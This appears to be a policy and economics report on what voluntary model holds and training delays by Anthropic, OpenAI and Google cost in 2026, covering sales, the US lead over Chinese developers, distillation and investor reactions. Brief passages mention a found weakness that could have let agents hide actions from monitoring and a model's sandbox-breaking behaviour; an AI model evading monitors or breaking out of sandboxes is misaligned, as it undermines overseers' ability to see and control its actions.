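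OpenAI may also have avoided a loss. According to an AFP report relayed by Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, the shelved model often ignored instructions and behaved unpredictably, and one public failure could have cost OpenAI more than it would have earned from five or six weeks of extra sales.

### Anthropic's delays in November

Anthropic announced its restraint on 30 November, three weeks after launching two strong models. Amodei's essay that day covered the pretraining delay and the pause in general releases. He blamed the pause on misuse filters "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. He also disclosed that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its controls.

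Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistook the six-week pretraining delay for the length of the release pause, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how long the release pause will last.

Anthropic also hasn't said when the release pause began, which matters because it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. Fable 5.2 went on general sale, while only vetted organizations could use Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic claimed that Fable 5.2's filters were as robust as Fable 5.1's while blocking about 55% fewer requests in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Three weeks later, Amodei said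 the filters were not good enough for new models.

Several explanations are possible. Anthropic may require better filters for more capable models, so filters adequate for Fable 5.2 would not be good enough for a stronger model it already has. It may have begun the pause after 9 November. Or Fable 5.2 may have been one of the launches Amodei said the company had pushed back, in which case its hold had already ended. The first explanation fits his wording best, since he tied the standard to capability.

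In the first case, Anthropic is losing whatever a model stronger than Fable 5.2 would add to its sales. That may not be much at first. Goel notes in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic advises customers to use Opus 5.5 for most work and Fable or Mythos for harder tasks. A still stronger model would sell mainly to customers who find Fable inadequate. The delay will cost more if OpenAI or Google releases a model that beats Fable 5.2 while Anthropic is still holding back its stronger one.

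The pretraining delay has no effect on sales in 2026. It will matter in 2027, when the next base model comes out or fails to come out. Anthropic has used the time to move dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees following, and to train sensitive models on isolated computers that are harder to steal from. It is still doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay but by no means all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He also said the pause would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

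The six-week delay is close to the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. If the next Claude would have led for only that long and no rival changes its schedule, Anthropic could lose its entire lead. The loss is smaller if all of Anthropic's later models are also delayed by six weeks.

### Google's limited release

Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, with restricted access at first, 9to5Google reported. The announcement came two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so Google had time to move the announcement in response but not to build the model.

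Google gained little from OpenAI's gap at first, because customers without access to Argon could not switch to it. Argon's limited release was also a hold of sorts, since Google offered the model to only some customers. It counts as voluntary restraint if Google was testing safeguards, as Anthropic was with Mythos, but not if Google was short of processors. The relevant date for measuring competition from Argon and the later Gemini 4 models is the day ordinary customers could buy them.

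### Signs that customers moved

Anthropic's November changes to pricing and usage limits, which a company can make in days, are the clearest candidate for a response to the holds. Anthropic cut Fable's price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and charged $40 per million output tokens, which made Fable a fifth cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. It also gave eligible paying subscribers one to three extra resets of their usage limits and let Pro subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable.

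GPT-6.1 Astra's absence is only one possible reason for the price cut. OpenAI's Sol had been on sale for six weeks at a quarter of Fable's new price, so Anthropic had reason to cut prices whether or not OpenAI released a better flagship. Fable 5.2 also produced answers up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and may have been cheaper to run. Anthropic was ten days from listing its shares and would have welcomed a burst of new usage.

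Company accounts don't show a rush of customers from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which included OpenAI's August pause and most of its September one. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to the strength of Astra, which would mean that customers in September were moving towards OpenAI even though it had just paused training, because it had also just released its best model. Fourth-quarter results, which Anthropic has not yet reported, will be better evidence of what OpenAI lost by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

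OpenAI's decision to turn away new Pro subscribers also suggests that demand exceeded its capacity. Some of those people may have subscribed to Claude instead, but OpenAI could not have served them at that point. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures for customers who switched during a hold, and the consumer surveys and app rankings from earlier in the year all predate Astra.

The autumn looked more dramatic in the benchmarks than in the accounts. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, where Astra had taken the lead six weeks earlier with 68.1%, and 49.1% on FrontierCode. Each company ran its own model and chose which tests to publish, and results on versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the computer-use test cannot be compared. A buyer who relied on these tables would have changed suppliers in September and again in November, and few businesses do that.

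### Whether outsiders can verify a delay

All these estimates rely on dates that the developers supplied. The technology blog Tech Trenches made this objection forcefully in December. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. A company could be praised for announcing a delay to a run that was never going to start in November, perhaps because its new data center was late.

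The blog also pointed out that everything Anthropic needed to sell arrived on time. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first call to slow down, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the shares listed. Anthropic delayed a training run that the public could not see and some unnamed releases. That is a fair description of 2026 sales, but delaying pretraining hurts a company the following year.

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before the essay, provides slight support for the company's account. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, and even Tech Trenches concluded that Anthropic had probably moved something. But the prospectus does not prove the original date or the motive, and it lists the delay among the risks to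 investors, where a company has reason to describe setbacks fully.

There is also some evidence about OpenAI's September pause from outside the company. After OpenAI reported the flaw it had found in Brotli, the tool's maintainers published a record of it and released repaired versions. This confirms that OpenAI did security testing of the kind it described, but not that it stopped training.

Developers reply that outside evaluators now have enough access to check. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator with that access could see whether a large training job was running and compare that with the planning documents. METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and a firm called Frontier Design also tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. If testers published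 the date they first received a model, outsiders would have independent evidence that it existed by then and could measure the hold from that date.

So far nobody has used this access to confirm a delay. METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, ending before the month in which the postponed run would have begun. It examined how fast research was going, and much of the evidence was redacted. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found several weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published. Evaluators with access can tell the public about a delay only if they are also allowed to report on it.

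Schedules should be easier to disclose than research results. A statement that a run planned for November had not started by the end of the month would tell competitors little beyond what Anthropic has already announced. A statement about Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models in research would also reveal little. As Tech Trenches observed, the company exempts safety and security work, decides for itself which work qualifies, and has not said that anyone checks the log.

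OpenAI offered a different kind of check on 30 November, when it said it would publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI regards perplexity as the closest thing to a model's IQ. A long pause in development could appear as a flat stretch in that record. But perplexity mainly reflects pretraining, and OpenAI halted reinforcement learning in August and September, so the record probably wouldn't have shown either pause. Such a record would be better suited to Anthropic's pretraining delay, but Anthropic hasn't promised to publish one.

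## Comparing a delay with the lead over Chinese developers

Opponents of a US law on testing frontier models care most about how a delay compares with the American lead over China, because the law would not slow Chinese developers. Amodei accepted that comparison in his first essay on pacing. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

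The comparison requires estimates of the lead and the delay in the same unit, and a decision about how much of the lead to keep. If the lead is seven months and policymakers want to keep at least three, they can accept a delay of up to four. Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer, which lets opponents call any delay too long.

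### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind, but they measure different things. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its Capabilities Index. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months. The test is lenient because it counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of simulated reruns of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score, the gap grew to six months.

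The gap in the same study is 8 index points. Epoch AI has found that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Four months is therefore best read as the shortest plausible time for an open model to have caught up.

OpenAI has released an open-weight model and Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed, so open-weight models and Chinese models are different categories. When Epoch AI compared countries instead, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

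*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured only skill at cyberattacks. It put two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations. A model with the hacking skill can also stall there because it plans badly over long stretches.

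The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind leading US models. DeepSeek's own paper said three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The later figures for the gap in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are close to the long-run average. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

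| Source | Period or date | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average | Chinese and American models, many kinds of test |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Open-weight and closed models, many kinds of test |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Two Chinese models and closed ones on cyberattacks |
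| Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months | Open-weight and closed models on furniture assembly from photographs |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 and closed models on cyber skills |

Some of these figures are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that people running private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may serve the open models badly. American companies also keep their strongest models in-house for months. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, in the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds two months to the lead for this reason, based on the writer's personal estimate.

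Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, called the gap "effectively closed" in 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). It reported that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March. A lead that is small in percentage terms can still represent a long time. Epoch AI's 8-point gap is only about 5% of a frontier score near 158, but the frontier takes more than half a year to rise by 8 points.

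Models also arrive in jumps, so a lead measured in months depends on which model is chosen for comparison. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing a Chinese model with the next US model above it underestimates the gap, while comparing it with the next one below overestimates it. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. It came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 1.9 points higher, and more than eight months after GPT-5, which scored 1.6 points lower. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through all the releases, which avoids having to choose one model for comparison.

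Seven months is a reasonable central estimate of the US lead in released models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quoted a similar range, six to nine months, from David Sacks, the former White House chief adviser on AI, who opposes slowing down.

### Whether repeated holds add up

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and holds each one for six weeks. Its researchers keep working during the holds, so they finish every model on schedule and each one comes out six weeks late. Customers still get a new model every four months. The developer's public lead over a rival on a fixed schedule is six weeks shorter than it would have been, and later holds don't shorten it further. If the developer stops holding models, its next release restores the old lead.

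Epoch AI's rate of 14 index points a year is measured from September 2024. Measured from April 2024, the rate is about 15, so a six-week delay that is never made up means a loss of 1.7 points, a twelve-week delay 3.5 and a four-month delay 5. The gap between closed and open models is 8 points, so six weeks is about a fifth of the lead and four months is more than three-fifths.

Losses accumulate only if a hold also delays the next model. If a fixed share of each hold passes through to the next model's schedule, the delay of any model is:

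delay = hold × (1 + share passed on × number of earlier holds)

| Models held so far | Nothing passed on | A quarter passed on | All passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 6 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 9 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 5 | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 30 weeks |

In the right-hand column, five six-week holds use up a seven-month lead almost exactly. In the left-hand column, the developer can hold every model for six weeks without ever using up the lead. Anyone who argues that delays will hand the lead to China therefore has to show that each delay also postpones the next model, at least in part.

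A hold could shorten the lead by reducing revenue, which would leave the developer less to spend on processors, but the effect would be small. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on its own should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, a developer with 10% less computing power falls about two weeks behind where it would have been, and the gap doesn't grow if the shortfall stays at 10%.

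Limits on using a new model in-house do accumulate, because they slow the research itself. According to Business Today, Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. During a wait, a developer loses only the extra speed the new model would have given. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new model makes research 10% faster than the last one did. The developer would lose 1.4 days of progress in a 14-day wait and nine days in a 90-day wait. With three models a year, the annual loss would be about four days or 27 days.

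A delay in pretraining delays the next model by the same amount, minus any time the researchers can recover. The right-hand column would apply to Anthropic's six-week delay if the company repeated it for every generation, but so far it has announced only one. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled about 25 days, or roughly one index point if none of that time could be recovered.

Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying the US is so little ahead that "every month counts". His argument has some merit if AI is speeding up its own development. If progress at the frontier doubled to 30 points a year, a six-week delay would amount to 3.5 points of progress instead of 1.7. But the laboratories with the best internal models would be the ones speeding up, and CFR thinks the gap may already be widening for that reason. Developers keep this advantage if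 they delay a release but continue using the model in-house.

China's other strengths are unlikely to matter much over a few weeks. Qian looked at several, including its supply of electricity and researchers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US but lacks the advanced chips to use it for AI. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

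### The Mythos hold and OpenAI's pauses

Chinese models did not close the gap while Anthropic held Mythos back. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, it scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, six points below GPT-5.2 Pro. By 20 April, Kimi K2.6 had improved on that by more than three points, but OpenAI was by then selling GPT-5.4 Pro, which was still six points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost eight points. The scores are quite uncertain, with a plausible range for Kimi K2.6 of about 148 to 159, so a small catch-up is possible, though a dramatic one can be ruled out.

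The American frontier kept advancing because OpenAI and Google kept releasing models. One company's delay shortens the national lead only if that company has the best model and no other US company fills the gap. On ChinaTalk's July podcast *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said the US had seemed to be getting further ahead for months, until Moonshot's Kimi K3 made people in American AI "a little bit afraid".

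Cyber skills matter most in this comparison, because they made Mythos dangerous. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang predicted in June that China would have a model that matched Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. His company's GLM-5.3 was already in use by 21 August, and Anthropic later conceded that it was close to Mythos at exploiting software flaws. On that date, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of much of the coding work that had made Anthropic rich.

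The public got Fable 5 on 9 June, 73 days before that article. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in mid-March, its public lead over GLM-5.3 in this skill would have been about five months. The hold cut it to about ten weeks. The hold shortened the overall US public lead in this skill by less, about five or six weeks, because GPT-5.5, which did as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network attack, went on sale on 23 April.

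The hold did not shorten the lead for defenders. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, and Anthropic's first partners had Mythos Preview about five months before GLM-5.3 was in use. That time mattered because, as Epoch AI reported in October, GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

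AISI's finding that the gap narrowed to between four and seven months is also unrelated to Mythos, because the models that GLM-5.2 caught up with were ones Anthropic and OpenAI had released normally in the previous November and February. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the larger jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Users moved towards Chinese models in these months. Four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese in April, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. By July, seven of the top ten were Chinese, including the first six, according to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*, which attributes the shift to price. In AISI's tests, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Customers who left to save money are unlikely to have stayed for Mythos, which cost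 far more than the models they were leaving. OpenRouter also measures usage in tokens, and cheap tokens bring in little money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September were too short to detect in any of these measures. Kimi K3 came out in July, before either pause, and Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.3 before OpenAI announced the first. In joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at attacking software but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In December, after both pauses, 80,000 Hours estimated the lead at six and a half months. This is slightly below the seven-month average, but the difference is well within the uncertainty.

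### OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025

OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, gpt-oss, is a better test of whether Chinese developers benefit from a delay, because it competed directly with models that Chinese companies gave away. OpenAI postponed it twice, but only the second postponement, for safety tests, was a hold. It lasted about three weeks, until the release on 5 August.

On 25 July, during the hold, Alibaba released a reasoning version of its Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It scored 145.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 140.8 for the larger gpt-oss model and 142.2 for DeepSeek's R1 update of 28 May. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so gpt-oss may have been as good as either. But if OpenAI had released it in mid-July, it would have come out only about ten days before Alibaba's model, and it would still have scored below DeepSeek's, which people could already download.

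There seem to be no usage figures for those three weeks alone. Over a longer period, programmers clearly moved to Chinese open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a report that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Sequoia invests in AI companies, but the rise is too large to be explained by how the figures were presented. It also lasted too long to be explained by a three-week delay. Qwen's share was highest after gpt-oss had been available for six months, during which people who wanted an American alternative could have switched back.

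OpenAI lost little or no revenue directly, since it gave gpt-oss away. If the delay hurt OpenAI, it did so by reducing its influence over what other developers build on. Sequoia reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, legally used text from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to begin post-training its own model, Inkling. A stronger gpt-oss might have won some of that role for OpenAI, but releasing the same model earlier would have made little difference.

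### What rivals learn from a released model

Chinese developers probably improve more slowly when American companies delay releases, because they train partly on American models' answers. A model that only vetted partners can use is much harder to distill. The calculations so far assume that Chinese developers improve at the same speed whatever American companies release.

Distillation is often legitimate, and many developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes this from adversarial distillation, in which a developer extracts answers from another company's model without permission. The copying company can target particular skills by choosing what to ask.

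The practice is widespread. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax alone made about 13 million of them, concentrating on coding by agents. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax between 130 billion and 325 billion tokens. ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba, disclosed in September, with 151 million exchanges. These counts indicate the scale of the companies' efforts but not how much their models improved as a result.

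IFP has made the most useful estimate of how much Chinese developers gain from distilling American models. It starts from the 13-month lead that American computing power should produce and concludes that distillation recovers about six and a half months. IFP had little evidence to calibrate this, mainly experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a company a few months behind can also buy the same training data and practice tasks for less and skip the experiments that failed.

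*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes this. It accepts that training on a frontier model's answers is a good way to start teaching a new model to reason, but denies that those answers are the main source of Chinese progress or that cutting them off would slow it much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* is also sceptical that followers with a tenth of the computing power can make up the difference by learning from the leaders. Even a company that understood a new model immediately would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would keep improving theirs in the meantime. This is compatible with IFP's estimate, which still puts China more than six months behind. The dispute is over what would happen if the supply of answers stopped, which nobody has been able to test.

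ChinaTalk argues that a longer hold would hardly change the gap between publicly released American and Chinese models. If following American models gains Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold every model for six months longer, they lose about six months of new models to learn from. The table applies the same reasoning to a twelve-week hold, under three assumptions about how much of the delay is passed on to Chinese developers.

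| Share of the hold that also delays the follower | Lead in released models | Lead in internal models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 weeks shorter | Unchanged |
| Half | 6 weeks shorter | 6 weeks longer |
| All | Unchanged | 12 weeks longer |

ChinaTalk's example, in the bottom row, overstates the benefit of a delay for a company that acts alone, because the follower can copy other models. While Anthropic held Mythos, Chinese developers could query Claude Opus throughout and GPT-5.5 from 23 April. Interconnects makes a related point about Claude's skill as an agent, which it considers unusually valuable to copy for now but expects to be less distinctive within months. If every American developer held its models for the same time, as a law might require, more of the delay would reach Chinese developers. Protection from distillation is therefore a better argument for a common rule than for a voluntary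 hold, in which one company loses sales and its American competitors share any protection.

GLM-5.3 suggests that the protection was limited for Mythos. GLM-5.3 was in use 73 days after Fable 5 went on sale, less than the three months Epoch allows for a new training run, and Fable 5's filters blocked much of the cyber work. Z.ai could have trained on some of Fable 5's answers late in post-training, but most of GLM-5.3's skill must have come from Z.ai's own research or other American models.

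Developers can also protect a model without delaying its release. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that this cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI's finding that testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If those results last, a delay adds little protection. They may not, because resellers in China offer Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell the conversations as training data. Rivals can also still copy the edits and commands a coding agent produces, because the programmer's computer has to receive them. Coding is where Chinese models are already closest to American ones, and where a release gives rivals the most to copy.

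## Whether restraint paid for itself and whether rivals copied it

The last step in estimating the cost of a hold is to subtract the developer's gains, such as publicity, trust among business customers, recruits or goodwill from governments. No developer has put a figure on any of these, but the gain needed to cover a given loss is easy to calculate.

Holding back Mythos probably cost Anthropic $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion in profit. At a 50% margin, the company would need $1.0 billion to $2.4 billion of extra sales to make that up. Its third-quarter sales were equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so a reputation for caution would have covered the cost if it raised sales by 1.5% to 3.6% for one year. The hold may have paid for itself, but nobody could detect a gain that small in the accounts of a company whose sales grew 45% in a single quarter.

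### What Anthropic got in return

Amodei argues that caution helps sales because "businesses value trust and reliability" (Fortune, 2025). But business customers mostly choose models by testing them, so Anthropic's reputation may matter less than Claude's skill at writing code. Project Glasswing is a likelier source of sales, because it introduced up to 200 organizations to Mythos Preview before the public could buy anything similar. Anthropic has not said how many went on to pay. Customers also complained about two of Anthropic's precautions, Fable 5's filters and the 30-day storage of their data.

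The evidence on recruiting comes mainly from Amodei, who wrote in his November essay that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Such recruits could be worth a lot, given that Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back a few researchers. But Amodei was describing responsible practices in general, and holding back models is only one of them.

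A reputation for safety also attracts people who leave if the company falls short of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Days before the company listed its shares, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke to them.

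Caution did little to protect Anthropic in Washington. The Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 three days after its release, although the government had helped test the safeguards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says the disclosure of Mythos's abilities prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, so Anthropic's warning may have made a suspension more likely. The company had more success with its proposal for outside evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large technology companies signed in September, called for similar steps.

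### Whether the warnings were advertising

Marcus made the charge in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after calling Mythos too dangerous for the public. He pointed out that the company's valuation had jumped in the meantime. He also noted that Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, had helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019, and he accused them of repeating the same trick for seven years. The New Republic likewise mentioned Amodei's warnings that month alongside Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion and its coming share sale.

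Anthropic's sales rose even faster than its valuation. In February, investors valued the company at $380 billion, about 27 times its run rate of $14 billion, and that valuation was still current in April. At the end of May they valued it at $965 billion, at most 21 times a run rate of more than $47 billion. If publicity about Mythos had pushed the price beyond what sales justified, the multiple should have risen. However, the multiple might have fallen further without the publicity, since investors usually pay less per dollar of sales as a company grows.

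The cost of a hold doesn't prove that the developer was sincere. A 1% increase in Anthropic's valuation in May would have been worth almost $10 billion on paper, about eight times the upper estimate of the profit it lost on Mythos. A company that cared only about its share price could reasonably have accepted that trade.

Tech Trenches bases its case on timing. Besides the ten days between Amodei's first essay and Opus 5.5, it notes that three days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its listing, Clark co-wrote a paper on AI that builds itself, and that Amodei's second essay came eleven days after the shares began trading. The blog concedes that it cannot prove anyone timed the warnings.

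The timing is more likely to be a coincidence than it looks, because Anthropic launches products and raises money so often. Between 1 June and 30 November 2026, it filed for its listing, released Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, published its prospectus and listed its shares. Of the 183 days in that period, 90 fell within eleven days of one of those six events. Three warnings on random dates would all have landed that close about one time in eight, and more often if Anthropic's other launches were counted. The pattern is therefore suggestive but weak evidence that the timing was deliberate.

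The best evidence against the charge that developers delay releases for publicity is the first Claude, which Anthropic held back for most of a year without telling the public. However, the company disclosed the delay six days before Claude went on sale. Mythos also supports Anthropic's case, since outsiders confirmed much of the danger. Partners used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws, and the UK's AI Security Institute independently tested its attacks. The warning about GPT-2 looks worse in retrospect, because OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse.

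Amodei replied less directly. In August, according to Fortune (2026), he wrote that a "glitzy marketing campaign" could not win back public trust and that critics should complain that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. His reply does not explain why Anthropic publicizes its holds.

Internal records could settle more of the dispute over motives than public statements can. Emails or planning documents from before an announcement would show whether the safety staff or the communications staff asked for the delay, and what launch date the company had planned. The number of models that developers have held back without saying so would also help, because a company that delays only when it can publicize the decision is probably advertising, at least in part. A developer can also delay a release out of real concern for safety and still profit from announcing it.

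### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay and the pause in general releases. WPXI reported that they closed at $106.45, up 15.9%. The company's $1.5 trillion valuation implies roughly 18 billion shares, so the day's gain was worth about $260 billion, almost four years of sales at the third-quarter rate. It seems unlikely that investors valued a six-week delay that highly.

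The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes as of that day's close. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds that track an index must buy shares in any company added to it. *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026) cites an estimate from the bank Berenberg that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month.

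Even that doesn't show that the index caused the rise, because MSCI had announced the addition beforehand and traders could have bought early. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) noted that SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July. Nolan also reported rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company did not confirm.

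The prospectus of 26 October had also already disclosed the delay, and the shares moved sharply for other reasons. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $121.04 on 3 December. A rise of 7% or even 16% is unremarkable in such a volatile stock. At most, the episode suggests that investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

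### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei has described Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold Claude back as a prisoner's dilemma. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile, that Amodei knew a release could bring his start-up of roughly 50 people fame and fortune. In a passage of the profile that the blog chatainews reposted, Amodei said he wanted to change the industry so that "everyone's incentivized to do the right thing."

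In the original story, two prisoners must each decide whether to betray the other. For AI developers, the choice is whether to hold a model or release it. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with developer A's rank first.

| | B holds its model | B releases its model |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds its model** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases its model** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding. A therefore does better by releasing in either case. B faces the same choice, so both release and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held.

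In 2022 Anthropic held back its model while OpenAI released one, which put Anthropic in the worst position. OpenAI did not know that Anthropic had decided to wait. Developers face this choice again with every new model, and cooperation can last in a repeated game if each player can see what the other did and respond next time. But outsiders can see a release far more easily than a decision to wait.

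Some critics dispute the ranks. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build AI as capable as people raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race. If developers would rather both wait than get ahead alone, the 4 and the 3 change places. Each then does best by waiting if it expects the other to wait, and outside inspectors could help to build that trust. This ranking fits powerful future systems better than the chatbots of 2022, whose release posed little danger to the companies that made them.

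### What models of AI races predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to estimate how much safety a race destroys, which ranks can't show. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

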